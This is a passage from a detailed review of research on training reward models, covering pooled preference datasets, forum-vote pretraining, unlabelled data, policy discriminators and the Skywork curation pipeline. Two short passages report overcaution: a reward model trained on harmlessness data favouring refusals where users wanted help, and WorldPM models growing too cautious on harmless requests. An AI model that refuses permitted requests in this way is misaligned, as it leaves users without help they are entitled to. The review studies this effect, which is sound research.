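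Weak base models may explain some of the flat curves. Most of the reward models in this study were too poor at Chat Hard and Reasoning to show differences between datasets, and a stronger model might have learned more from the extra pairs. Weak base models don't explain the results on Chat and Safety, where the datasets differed clearly and adding pairs didn't close the gaps.

### Pooling the public datasets

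Liu and colleagues at Skywork tested what happens when the extra pairs come from other sources. They trained one reward model on each of 39 popular public datasets and another on all of them together. The model trained on the best single dataset, a mix the Allen Institute assembled for its smallest OLMo 2 model, averaged 69.4 on the seven tests. The model trained on all 39 averaged 68.9. They conclude that adding more pairs doesn't by itself make a better reward model.

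Half a point is too little to show that pooling does harm, because scores for similar subsets of the team's own data vary by 0.6 points. The Allen Institute's seven mixes for its OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 models, which probably share many pairs, range from 68.1 to 69.4. The top score is also likely to be partly luck, because it is the highest of 39 noisy results.

The deficit also comes entirely from one test, RewardBench, where the pool scored 79.5, behind 25 of the 39 single datasets and 4.7 points behind the OLMo mix. Over the other six tests, the pool averaged 67.1 and the OLMo mix 66.9, and no single dataset beat the pool.

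The pool's failure to improve matters more than its half-point loss. A set from the open-source project RLHFlow, with about 80,000 pairs going by its name, also averaged 68.9. Judging by their names, the larger datasets alone contain about 1.5 million pairs, ignoring overlaps, which is more than four doublings of 80,000. If each doubling added one point, the pool should have scored about four points higher than the RLHFlow set. The pool does beat the median single dataset by 3.2 points, so a developer who doesn't know which dataset to choose would gain by using them all.

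Training length may have favoured the pool. If the team used its development settings, with one pass over the data and 256 pairs per update, a dataset of 10,000 pairs would have given the model about 39 updates and the pool several thousand. Malik and colleagues found that more than one pass can help, contrary to the usual advice, so some small datasets might have done better with longer training. *Skywork-Reward* (2024), the paper on the first Skywork generation, describes a fairer design, with two passes over a set of 378,000 pairs to bring the number of updates close to that for a set of 700,000. The 39-dataset comparison does not separate the amount of data from the amount of training in this way. The same paper's later run with 12 million additional pairs is better evidence for the claim that uncurated data stops helping.

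### Which skills carry over?

The individual scores are more informative than the averages. The table includes the best single dataset for each test, with its score in bold.

| Training data | PPE Preference | RMB | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 39 pooled | 65.5 | 73.7 | 63.3 | 64.0 | 70.2 | 79.5 | 65.8 | 68.9 |
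| OLMo 2 1B mix | 63.1 | 72.4 | 61.4 | 66.5 | 71.4 | 84.2 | **66.7** | 69.4 |
| RLHFlow 80K, with safety | 66.2 | 66.8 | 62.6 | 63.6 | **73.5** | 84.9 | 64.4 | 68.9 |
| COIG-P | 62.7 | **74.2** | 61.9 | 61.8 | 72.8 | 83.6 | 61.1 | 68.3 |
| Infinity-Preference | 62.8 | 64.0 | 60.6 | 64.0 | 70.6 | **88.1** | 61.0 | 67.3 |
| Tulu 2.5 | 66.6 | 70.4 | 60.6 | **67.9** | 71.4 | 76.7 | 55.7 | 67.1 |
| UltraInteract | 60.0 | 60.2 | **64.4** | 61.4 | 69.8 | 81.3 | 47.4 | 63.5 |
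| Chatbot Arena 55K | 67.1 | 59.0 | 64.0 | 62.8 | 55.6 | 75.0 | 54.3 | 62.5 |
| Chatbot Arena 100K | **69.4** | 57.3 | 60.3 | 59.8 | 58.4 | 74.5 | 52.2 | 61.7 |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 41.9 | 36.1 | 49.2 | 47.4 | 56.3 | 51.3 | 31.3 | 44.8 |

A different dataset ranks first on each of the seven tests. Some of the margins are small enough to be due to chance, but the results for the two Arena datasets differ clearly from the rest. Reward models trained on them rank first and second on PPE Preference, but that test also uses Arena votes, so these results reflect learning from a familiar source rather than transfer. On RM-Bench the same two models score 55.6 and 58.4, not far above the 50 that a model would get by judging style alone. Training on Arena votes may have led them to favour length and formatting, though the averages are not enough to confirm this.

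Comparing the two Arena releases also gives a rough check of the four-dataset study. Going from 55,000 to 100,000 votes raised accuracy by 2.3 points on PPE Preference and 2.8 on RM-Bench. Scores on the other five tests fell by 0.5 to 3.7 points, and the average fell too. The releases may differ in more than size, but the result resembles what Shen and colleagues found, in that training on more votes improved accuracy on votes from the same site but mostly didn't improve it elsewhere.

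Adding a small amount of data from a missing domain can help more. RLHFlow also published a version of its 80,000-pair set without safety data, and judging by their names, the two sets differ by only about 2,000 pairs. The version with safety data averaged 2.7 points higher and scored 73.5 on RM-Bench, compared with 64.4 for the version without. RM-Bench's safety prompts probably account for much of that gain.

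A reward model trained only on the harmlessness data from HH-RLHF agreed with Arena voters on 41.9% of the pairs in PPE Preference, which is worse than guessing. The test is far too large for chance to explain this. The model has probably learned to favour refusals and caution where users wanted help, much as Anthropic's harmlessness-trained models did in 2022. Its scores on PPE Correctness and JudgeBench are also below 50%, but close to it. Its lowest score, 31.3 on RewardBench 2, is above chance for most of that test. Its 36.1 on RMB is harder to interpret because RMB includes lists of responses.

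### Why can a pool fall short?

Conflicting labels may limit how much extra preference pairs help, but random errors and systematic conflict have different effects. Suppose 90% of readers prefer answer A to answer B, and someone then flips 30% of the labels at random. A now wins 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of the comparisons. A's lead is smaller, but a reward model with enough data would still rank A first.

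Shen and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by flipping some on purpose. They describe accuracy as largely unaffected until 30 to 40% of the labels were wrong, although the predicted probabilities drifted towards 50%. With 30% flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. These percentages overstate the models' robustness, because guessing alone would keep a good share of peak accuracy. A model that kept 89% of a 70% peak would score about 62%, losing nearly two fifths of its margin over chance. Even so, random mislabelling would have to be very common to cancel the benefit of a much larger dataset.

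When two datasets conflict systematically, training on both can reverse the reward model's ranking of responses in the smaller one. Suppose one dataset rewards refusals, another rewards compliance, and the first has three times as many pairs. The loss is lowest when the model gives refusal a 75% probability of being preferred, so it gets every conflicting pair from the smaller dataset wrong unless it can tell from the prompt which standard applies. *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes the general case. Simple mixing weights dataset *i* by its share of all the pairs, |*D*ᵢ| / |*D*|, so the reward model is likely to drift towards the largest source.

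That drift is a theoretical argument, but there is experimental evidence of the underlying disagreement. Zeng and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model on each of five sources of human preferences and tested it on the others. Training on one source could lower accuracy on another, and harmlessness data shifted the scores in the opposite direction from the other four sources. They also report that, among models from 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, larger ones handle mixed preferences better. Pooling may therefore hurt a small reward model more than a large one.

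Changing the mix of topics could do harm even without conflicting standards. *DMoERM* (2024), which proposes separate expert modules for different tasks, tests this directly with three categories of prompt.

| Training data | Roleplay | Chitchat | Text creation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplay | 56.7 | 51.1 | 49.8 | 52.5 |
| Chitchat | 52.4 | 54.3 | 50.3 | 52.3 |
| Text creation | 50.8 | 51.0 | 58.1 | 53.3 |
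| All three | 52.0 | 51.5 | 54.8 | 52.8 |

In every category, the pooled reward model scored 2.8 to 4.7 points lower than the model trained on that category alone, even though it had all of the same pairs and more. Its overall average is half a point below that of the best single-category model, the same gap as in the Skywork comparison. But all these accuracies are close to guessing, so the small differences are weak evidence. We also can't tell from this test whether the topics themselves interfered with each other or annotators applied different standards to each.

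Pooling datasets doesn't always lower accuracy. *HAF-RM* (2024) combined equal samples from five preference datasets, and ordinary reward-model training on the mix was roughly as accurate as training on each dataset separately. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the assistant on the pairs without a separate reward model, lost much more accuracy on two of the five. Equal sampling may have helped by preventing one large source from dominating, but the experiment didn't include an unequal mix for comparison.

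Repeated sources are a plausible explanation, but none of these experiments isolates their effect. The 39 datasets include four mixes for OLMo 2, three for Tulu 3, three versions of HelpSteer and two Arena releases, so the number of distinct pairs is probably well below the total. Repeated pairs add little new information and give their source extra weight.

Removing duplicates solves only part of the problem. Liu and colleagues discarded a pair from their own collection if its conversation, chosen answer and rejected answer all matched those of another pair. That rule would keep both pairs when two datasets contain the same answers but disagree about which is better, or when they reuse a prompt with slightly different answers.

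The last explanation is that pooling encourages shortcuts. In early trials, Liu and colleagues saw reward models pick up spurious cues, such as text format, when the training data mixed pairs with opposite preferences. Opposite labels may cancel out on the substance of the answers, leaving the model to learn surface features that happen to correlate with both sets of labels. The team gives no figures and describes these observations as under-studied.

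There is even less evidence that length makes pooled data fail. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), an audit of open preference datasets, found examples in the Code-Preference-Pairs dataset where the two programs do the same thing and the chosen one merely has more comments. A reward model could learn to prefer longer code from such pairs, but showing that this makes a pool fail would require training on pooled pairs with matched lengths.

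### A case where more data kept helping

In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) found steady gains from more data, using a quite different kind of label. Their 8-billion-parameter reward model guides agents, which are language models that act step by step in an environment such as a shopping website or a text game.

The training data came from an agent that explored each task repeatedly, with its attempts arranged in a tree. Each point in the tree is a state, meaning the task plus everything the agent has done and seen so far. From a new state, the agent continued to the end of the task several times, and the environment scored each final result between 0 and 1. The average of those scores became the state's initial value, which later exploration refined. The reward model learned to predict these values by minimising the squared error, without using any preference pairs.

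In the main test, the agent made five attempts at a task and the reward model picked one. Without a reward model, the agent averaged 52.7 over nine tasks. With a reward model trained on 4,000 states, it averaged 57.6, and the score then rose by about the same amount each time the data doubled, with no sign of levelling off. With the final reward model, it averaged 61.5. If that model was trained on the roughly 48,000 states at the end of the curve, the gain was about 1.1 points per doubling.

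The curve averages the three tasks that supplied the training data with the six unseen ones, so it doesn't show how much of the growth came from new domains. The final scores do show transfer, because adding the reward model raised the agent's score on five of the six unseen tasks. The score rose from 52.1 to 70.6 on Babyai, a planning task, but fell from 37.7 to 33.3 on Pddl, a text game.

Here too, the reward model trained on all three tasks did better on most of the nine tasks than reward models trained on one task each. Xia and colleagues credit the variety of tasks, although the combined training set was also larger.

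Unlike the labels in the public preference datasets, these all come from one process and are based on outcomes that the environment measured. A high value always means that the agent is likely to complete more of the task, so what counts as good is the same across tasks, whereas helpfulness and harmlessness annotators can disagree about it. The errors come largely from the limited number of attempts used to estimate each value, and more data can average out this noise.

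This fits the idea that conflicting standards limit the usefulness of a pool of preference data, but it doesn't prove it, because *AgentRM* also differs from the other studies in its loss function, tasks and measure of success. A cleaner test would label the same agent attempts once by outcome and once by human preference, then compare how reward models trained on each set of labels improve as the data grows.

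## What happens when preferences are taken from the web by the million?

Web forums hold far more preference data than the public datasets do, and their users consistently express preferences by voting answers up or down. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of three sizes, up to 72 billion parameters, on about 15 million pairs drawn from such votes. They tested the models on material far from the training source as the amount of training data grew, so their results show how model size and data together affect accuracy on new domains.

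### From votes to pairs

The pairs come from StackExchange, a network of moderated question-and-answer sites on subjects from programming to physics. The team also tried Reddit and Quora, but reward models trained on StackExchange did better on other kinds of data. Each question is a prompt, and each answer's score is its upvotes minus downvotes, plus one if the asker accepted it. Two answers to the same question form a preference pair if their scores differ, and the higher-scoring one is labeled "chosen". Most questions have only one answer, so they yield no pairs. The remaining pairs contain roughly 30 billion tokens (words or word fragments).

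In one of these pairs, about finding freelance web work, the chosen answer has 11 votes and the rejected one 8. To test whether such narrow margins make weak labels, the team trained separate reward models on pairs with different margins. Models trained on pairs decided by one or two votes were nearly as accurate on PPE's checkable answers as models trained on pairs decided by eleven or more (59.4% against 60.5%), and more accurate on RM-Bench (75.2% against 71.1%). They were clearly less accurate only on RewardBench (79.9% against 85.2%).

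The topic of the questions also made little difference. A reward model trained only on the mathematics site scored 62.9% on Chatbot Arena votes and 83.3% on RewardBench, while one trained on the whole network scored 62.8% and 84.4%. Votes on mathematics answers apparently carry information about what makes an answer good in general chat.

For the main runs, the team trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters using the Bradley-Terry loss and about 10,000 pairs per update. Each model saw every pair only once, so it couldn't lower its training loss by memorising pairs. The team periodically measured the loss on outside tests.

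### What the loss curves show

Some of the curves follow a power law: the loss is proportional to *X*^(−α), where *X* is the number of training pairs and α is a positive constant. Each doubling of *X* then multiplies the loss by 2^(−α). With α = 0.1, for example, each doubling cuts the loss by about 7%.

The table shows what happened to the loss as the number of votes grew.

| Tests | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
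|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial: factual errors (RM-Bench chat), OffsetBias, LLMBar | Falls on all three | Falls on all three | Falls on all three |
| Objective: two tests in coding, one each in mathematics, general knowledge, graduate-level science and instruction following | Improves on none | Falls slightly on one coding test and on instruction following; rises on the other coding test and on science | Falls on all six |
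| Subjective: Arena votes, HelpSteer2, GPT-4's helpfulness ratings in RMB | No steady fall | Levels off or rises | Levels off or rises |
| Harmlessness part of RMB | Falls | Levels off | Rises |

The adversarial results are the most encouraging. OffsetBias, like LLMBar, pairs good answers with polished but faulty ones. Training on more StackExchange votes reduced the loss on adversarial tests at every model size, even though nobody wrote the StackExchange answers to deceive a reward model. Wang and colleagues conclude that reward models may misjudge polished but faulty answers because they were trained on too little data.

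The subjective group consists of the Arena votes, GPT-4's ratings, and HelpSteer2, which was rated by trained annotators who followed written guidelines. Training on more votes didn't steadily improve the loss on any of the three, and the 72-billion-parameter model did about as well as the 7-billion-parameter one.

On RMB's harmlessness pairs, only the largest model got worse with more data. Wang and colleagues trace part of this to harmless requests that sound dangerous. The loss on these requests rose late in training, while the loss on truly harmful ones fell and then levelled off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models became too cautious. Forum votes contain little direct information about when to refuse, so it isn't surprising that the models didn't learn this from more of them.

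At around 12.6 million pairs, the training loss of the 72-billion-parameter model suddenly dropped and its gradients (the signals that drive each update) briefly spiked. The team calls this a "moment of epiphany" and suggests that the model had found a more general way to represent preferences. The learning rate was constant by then, so a scheduled change in the settings doesn't explain the drop. But this happened only once, in one run, and the team's later experiments found large benefits from a version saved at 5 million pairs, well before the drop.

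### Does judging correctness need a very large model?

Wang and colleagues describe the objective results as emergence, meaning that an ability is missing in small models and appears in large ones. Three sizes can't show where the threshold lies, or whether there is one. The largest model has ten times as many parameters as the next, and the ability could have grown steadily across that gap. Testing the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 would have been a useful check. All three models belong to one family and were trained on preferences from one source.

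Training settings may have limited the smallest model's performance. The team used the same learning rate for every size and tested other rates only at 7 billion parameters. The Skywork team's development settings suggest that smaller models may need a higher rate.

Another complication is that the team measured loss, which overconfidence can raise even while accuracy improves. Two of the team's smaller runs suggest that a 7-billion-parameter model learns something about correctness from votes. It averaged 62.1% on PPE's objective tests after training on 800,000 StackExchange pairs and 63.2% after 2 million, and its RM-Bench accuracy rose from 72.5% to 74.0%. These gains are small, but the data grew only 2.5-fold, and they count against the idea that a model this size can't learn correctness.

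Small models trained on other data do even better. Skywork's 0.6-billion-parameter model, for example, scored 68.3% on PPE Correctness. So small models can learn to prefer correct answers, though a large model may be necessary to learn this from forum votes, which probably also reward clear writing and quick replies.

### Does style explain the subjective results?

Wang and colleagues suspect that many human and AI judges reward long, heavily formatted answers, while their reward models rely less on length as training continues. To test this, they gave the style of the answers its own term in the prediction:

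*R* = α*D* + β·*Z*

Here *D* is the gap between the two scores. *Z* holds the differences between the answers in length and in the number of lists, headers and bold passages. *R* replaces the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula. For each test, the team chose the α and β that gave the lowest loss. If the voters in a test prefer long answers, β accounts for that preference, so the reward model is no longer penalized for lacking it. For comparison, the team also fitted α alone with β set to zero.

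The correction lowered the loss considerably on Arena votes and GPT-4's ratings, and by more for larger models and longer training. Style had hidden some of the benefit of size, since with the correction the 72-billion-parameter model did better overall than the 7-billion-parameter one, though it remained slightly behind on GPT-4's ratings.

The style account does not explain why more data failed to help. Even after the correction, the loss didn't improve as training went on, and Wang and colleagues leave this as an open question. Their results on HelpSteer2 are also hard to reconcile with the style account, because there the correction made almost no difference and the loss still didn't fall. Overconfidence doesn't fully explain the problem either, because fitting α rescales all the score gaps, which removes any general tendency to make them too wide.

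The 7-billion-parameter runs on StackExchange scored only about 63% on Arena votes. This may be because StackExchange voters and chatbot users want different things, and length and formatting are only part of the difference. Disagreement among voters is unlikely to be the reason, because Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 77.3%.

The team's best-of-N experiment fits this explanation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each prompt in two benchmarks, Arena Hard and AlpacaEval, and reward models saved at different points in training chose the best one. Language models then judged the chosen answers. On Arena Hard, where the judge is instructed to value helpful, relevant and concise answers, the choices improved until the reward models had trained on about 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, where the judge is instructed only to pick the best answer from a human perspective,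 the 72-billion-parameter model made its best choices after 0.6 million pairs. The benchmarks also have different prompts, so the judges' instructions may not be the only cause of the difference.

### Votes as preparation for labelled data

If a model learns useful skills but the wrong standard from the votes, a modest amount of labelled data should correct the standard and keep the skills. Wang and colleagues tested this by continuing to train their 7- and 72-billion-parameter models on each of three preference datasets: HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (about 100,000) and the RLHFlow set (about 800,000). For comparison, they trained ordinary Qwen2.5 models on the same pairs.

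The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from starting with the vote-trained model. It uses the team's style-corrected scores.

| Tests (number) | 7B, HelpSteer2 | 7B, UltraFeedback | 7B, RLHFlow | 72B, HelpSteer2 | 72B, UltraFeedback | 72B, RLHFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective (3) | +1.4 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Objective (8) | +2.6 | +2.1 | +1.6 | +5.2 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
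| Adversarial (3) | +4.8 | +1.4 | +1.3 | +3.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Safety (4) | +2.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| All (18) | +2.6 | +1.2 | +1.3 | +3.3 | +1.4 | +0.3 |

The votes help most when labelled pairs are scarce. For the 72-billion-parameter model, the average gain falls from 3.3 points with HelpSteer2 to 0.3 with RLHFlow. The decline is less regular for the 7-billion-parameter model, where the gain with RLHFlow is slightly larger than with UltraFeedback. The three datasets also differ in content and quality, so size may not be the only reason for the trend.

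The paper's text gives the size of the RLHFlow set as 800,000 pairs, but the dataset it links to has "80K" in its name. The larger figure is probably right, because Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, list the datasets behind a published RLHFlow training recipe, and these add up to about 849,000 pairs. If so, the Skywork pool of 39 datasets was only about twice as large as the RLHFlow set, and it is less surprising that the pool did not beat it.

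Some individual gains are large. On RM-Bench's code pairs, the 72-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2 rose from 60.8% to 69.3%. But with RLHFlow, the model of that size lost accuracy on seven of the eighteen tests, including a drop from 87.8% to 86.2% on RM-Bench's mathematics pairs. With UltraFeedback, the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 91.8% to 89.5% on RewardBench's safety section.

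Training on labelled data can also undo some of what a model learned from votes. Wang and colleagues report that their vote-trained models scored around 90% on RM-Bench's factual-error pairs before training on any labelled data. After training on UltraFeedback, the 72-billion-parameter model scored 79.5%, slightly below the 80.2% scored by the model that was never trained on votes.

The style correction understates the benefit on adversarial pairs in ordinary use, where nobody adjusts a reward model's scores with weights fitted to the test's labels. Without the correction, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 63.8% on OffsetBias, and starting from votes raised this to 82.4%. On the factual-error pairs, accuracy rose from 51.9%, close to guessing, to 65.1%.

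Average accuracy on the eight objective tests shows how votes, labelled data and size combine.

| Labelled pairs | 7B | 7B after votes | 72B | 72B after votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 67.3 | 69.9 | 69.7 | 74.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 68.1 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 75.5 |
| RLHFlow | 72.4 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.0 |

When HelpSteer2 was the only labelled data, pretraining the smaller model on votes helped about as much as making it ten times larger. Doing both added 7.6 points, more than the 5.0-point sum of the separate gains. Size seems to help more when there is enough data. However, at both sizes, training on the RLHFlow pairs alone gave better results than pretraining on 15 million votes and then training on HelpSteer2. So pretraining on votes is useful alongside a good labelled set, but it doesn't make up for lacking one.

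The experiment can't show how much of the benefit comes from the votes themselves, because the vote-trained models were also trained on billions of tokens of technical questions and answers that the comparison models did not get at this stage. Training on the same answers with shuffled votes would separate the effect of the votes from the effect of the extra text.

### Pairs made from running text

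Fan and colleagues used no votes. They joined web pages about mathematics into a long stream and cut it into chunks of 1,536 tokens. The first 512 tokens of each chunk serve as the prompt and the other 1,024 as the chosen answer. The rejected answers are the continuations from the other chunks in the same batch, so a batch of 32 chunks gives 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons. In each comparison, the reward model has to identify which continuation belongs to the prompt.

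Training on these comparisons used the Bradley-Terry loss plus a small penalty on the square of every score, which keeps the scores near zero. Each run used 11 million tokens, or about 7,200 chunks, compared with WorldPM's 30 billion tokens.

On RewardBench 2, a reward model built on Llama-3.2-3B improved by up to 7.7 points over its untrained starting point. The gain reached 16.1 points in mathematics, 5.4 in safety and 7.4 on the remaining domains. The safety gain is the most surprising, because a web page about cuboids doesn't teach a model when to refuse. Perhaps the model learned to judge more generally whether an answer fits its prompt, which would help a little in almost every domain.

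These are peak gains, and the peaks for different domains may come from different points in training. In one variant, the best average gain was only 0.8 points, although the best gain in every group of domains was at least 1.7. Choosing the best point by test score also makes the method look better than it would in practice. The baseline is uncertain too, since the untrained Llama model averaged about 26% across five random initialisations, close to chance, with a 95% confidence interval from 22.3% to 29.7%. A safety gain of five points is not much larger than that uncertainty.

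The final Llama-3.2-3B model scored 36.2, while Skywork's reward model of the same size and base family scored 74.7. Fan and colleagues' best model, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 57.0, beating InternLM2-7B-Reward (53.3), which was trained on 2.4 million labelled pairs. On the original RewardBench, however, InternLM2 scored 87.6 and their model 73.8. The Qwen model had been instruction-tuned before it was trained on the web text, so its score is weaker evidence of what the text contributed.

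The gains depended heavily on the choice of rejected continuations. When the researchers cut the text only at sentence boundaries, the best average gain fell from 7.7 points to 0.8. They explain that this method discarded many passages, so the chunks in a batch came from unrelated pages and the wrong continuations were easy to spot. With free cutting, many wrong continuations came from the same page and differed in finer ways. Free cuts also often fall mid-sentence, so the comparison changes both where the wrong continuations come from and where the text is cut. Larger batches, which supply more wrong continuations, also raised the best average gain, from 1.0 points at 8 chunks to 6.7 at 16.

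Fan and colleagues present their method as a way to avoid annotation costs, but their own estimates suggest that these costs are modest when a language model does the labelling. They estimate that generating and labelling the RLHFlow recipe's 849,000 pairs would cost about $5,700 at GPT-4o's prices, or less than a cent per pair. The method could save much more where people have to do the labelling.

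### Learning from answers without labels

Answers that nobody has compared are another cheap source of training data. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) used such answers to begin training a different kind of reward model. GRAM reads a prompt with two answers and predicts the letter "A" or "B" for the better one, so it keeps the base model's word-predicting layer. It first learns to write both answers given only the prompt, then learns from labelled pairs to choose between answers.

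The second stage uses label smoothing, which treats each label as slightly uncertain. If *d* is the gap between the model's internal scores for "A" and "B", and "A" is the labelled winner, the loss is

−(1 − ε) log σ(*d*) − ε log σ(−*d*) = −log σ(*d*) + ε*d*

where σ(*d*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*)). The first term on the right is the Bradley-Terry loss and the second penalises wide gaps. With the team's setting of ε = 0.1, the loss for a pair is lowest when the model gives the label a probability of 90%, so pushing the gap wider no longer pays.

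The unlabelled data were answer pairs from Unified-Feedback, a public preference collection, with the labels removed. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs from that collection and on RewardBench.

| Model and training | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, ordinary scoring model | 69.3 | 74.1 |
| 8B, predicts "A" or "B" | 66.8 | 80.0 |
| 8B, with label smoothing | 67.9 | 80.7 |
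| 8B, GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 |
| 3B, with label smoothing | 66.2 | 79.0 |
| 3B, GRAM | 70.6 | 83.6 |

More than half of GRAM's 11-point lead over the ordinary scoring model comes from the change of format, and about 4.4 points come from the first training stage, which uses unlabelled data. Increasing GRAM's size from 3 to 8 billion parameters added only 1.5 points, and the smaller GRAM model beat the larger model trained without that first stage. Accuracy generally rose with more unlabelled pairs, but most of the improvement came from the first 200,000.

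Wang, Gan and colleagues also tested whether unlabelled answers help when none of them come from the target domain. They trained models on 100,000 unlabelled pairs and then on 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries. In one version, they used GPT-4o to remove everything related to summarisation from the unlabelled pairs.

| Unlabelled data | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 |
| General, without summarisation | 67.4 |
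| General, with summarisation | 71.6 |
| Summarisation only | 74.7 |

Data from other domains therefore supplied 10.9 of the 18.2 points between the lowest and highest scores. If the 56.5% baseline was an ordinary scoring model, some of that gain comes from the format. The test also measures how well a reward model adapts to a domain from a few thousand labels, which is easier than judging a domain without any labels from it.

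### Training a reward model to tell language models apart

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, generated their own comparisons. Their method, POLAR, takes two language models from a varied pool. The first answers a prompt twice, and the second answers it once. The reward model is given one of the first model's answers as a reference and must score that model's other answer above the second model's. Nobody has to judge the quality of the answers, so developers can generate as many examples as they can afford.

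A shorter second stage adds human preferences. People rank three answers, the best becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst. When used, the model scores an answer by how closely it resembles a good reference, which someone has to supply for every prompt.

To study scaling, Dou and colleagues trained five models of between 50 million and 1 billion parameters on up to 54 billion tokens. They fitted the validation loss *L* to the number of parameters *N* and, separately, to the amount of computation *C*:

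*L* = 0.9 *N*^(−0.0425)

*L* = 2.4 *C*^(−0.0342)

Both curves fit well, with *R*² values of about 0.99, but the exponents are small. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 2.9%, and doubling the computation lowers it by 2.3%. Across the whole twentyfold range of sizes, the loss falls by 12%, from about 0.42 to 0.37 according to the formula. This loss also measures how well the reward model tells language models apart, so the smooth curve doesn't show that judgements of human preference improve at the same rate.

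The released POLAR models, with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters, had about the same preference accuracy. Both did better than the reward models Dou and colleagues compared them with. On average, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 5.8 points higher than a 72-billion-parameter WorldPM model fine-tuned on UltraFeedback. On science and technical questions, it scored 81.0%, against 54.8% for the best competitor.

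That comparison favours POLAR because the main test gave it the top-ranked answer to each RMB question as a reference and had it choose between the second and third. Dou and colleagues also tried putting the reference in the other models' prompts and kept each model's better result, but those models had not been trained to use one. When they skipped the first training stage and kept the references, their models remained competitive on preference accuracy. The references and the ranked answers therefore probably explain much of the lead.

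The first stage made a clearer difference when the reward models were used to train an assistant, InternLM3-8B-Instruct. The table gives the assistant's average score on 20 benchmarks, which was 56.5 before this training.

| Reward model | 1.8B | 7B | Gain from size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full POLAR | 62.6 | 63.2 | 0.6 |
| Without the first stage | 59.5 | 60.8 | 1.3 |
| Without the first stage or references | 57.6 | 59.7 | 2.1 |

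The small model trained with both stages did better than the large one trained without the first stage, and the advantage of size shrank as the training and the references improved. How much size helps may depend on the assistant. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the larger POLAR model led to an average score 3.6 points higher than the smaller one did, even though the two predicted preferences almost equally well.

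## How does curation change what additional data is worth?

A reward model trained on the pooled public preference datasets was no better than one trained on the best of them alone. Either the extra pairs contain little new information, or bad labels hide the information they contain. Liu and colleagues at Skywork tested the second possibility by measuring how quickly a reward model improved on the public pairs with and without relabelling and filtering.

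The team began with a pool of 40 million public preference pairs, which they call SynPref-40M. More than 99% of the pairs contain at least some text written by language models. Requests for information make up 40% of the pool, coding 33%, and creative writing only 4%. The team first tried generating new answers to the collected prompts, but this cost too much at this scale. They therefore kept the public answers and decided only which pairs to use and which answer in each pair should win.

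People help curate just under a million pairs over eight guided rounds, and an automatic stage then curates the rest.

### How people make the gold labels

An invented pair of answers shows how the pipeline works. A user asks at what temperature water boils in Denver, which is about 1,600 metres above sea level. Answer A is long and neatly formatted, and gives 100°C. Answer B correctly gives about 95°C in a single sentence. The public dataset lists A as the chosen answer, perhaps because the language model that rated the pair scored A higher for its layout.

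Before anyone judges a pair, language models write a short description of it. The description covers the type of task, whether the preference is objective, how controversial it is, what qualities the user would want, and how to judge the pair. The Denver pair would be described as an objective, uncontroversial request for information, with a note to check the figure against the city's altitude. When people reviewed 500 of these descriptions, they agreed with the task type 96% of the time and with whether the preference was objective 87% of the time.

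Human annotators start with the 80,000 pairs from *Skywork-Reward*. They correct the descriptions and decide which answer is better, and these decisions are the "gold" labels. For factual questions they must use a search engine, and for code they have a language model run the program. They may consult leading language models but may not leave the decision to them.

Fewer than twenty annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels in total, at an estimated 10 to 70 cents each. Even 120,000 labels is less than half a percent of the 26 million pairs in the final training set, so the pipeline depends on extending a small number of human labels to a very large number of pairs.

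### How the pipeline finds similar pairs

Each guided round starts by training a reward model on the "silver" set, the pairs that language models have labelled, and testing it on the gold set. Suppose the gold set includes a question about boiling an egg in La Paz, and the reward model wrongly prefers a long answer that gives the cooking time at sea level. The team then searches the unverified pool for pairs with a similar prompt and description. If *p* is the probability that the reward model gives to the gold label, the number of pairs to retrieve is

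*k* = 8 if *p* ≤ 0.5

*k* = ⌈8(1 − *p*)⌉ if *p* > 0.5

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. A mistake always brings in eight new pairs. A narrow success with *p* = 0.55 brings in four, and a confident one with *p* = 0.9 brings in one. The search therefore concentrates on outright mistakes, and one of the eight pairs it finds for the La Paz question could be the Denver pair.

Several language models then judge the Denver pair. To guide them, the team searches again, this time for gold pairs that resemble it, and puts up to eight in the prompt with their human verdicts. The prompt would include, for instance, an annotator's preference for a plain, correct answer about La Paz over a polished, wrong one. The team randomises the order of the answers, asks for repeated verdicts, and combines them first within each model and then across models.

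In the example, the judges choose B, so the public label was wrong. The team can drop the pair or reverse its label. It then adds the round's new labels to the training data and retrains the reward model before the next round.

### How two reward models filter the rest

Having several large language models judge all of the remaining 39 million or so pairs would be too expensive, so two reward models do most of the sorting in the automatic stage. One is a "gold" reward model trained only on human-verified pairs. The other is the best reward model from the guided rounds, which was trained on the silver set.

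The team keeps a pair if the gold reward model agrees with its public label and either the best reward model or the language-model judges also agree with that label. The team consults the judges only when the best reward model disagrees with the label. About 5 million pairs passed this filter without a description or a new label.

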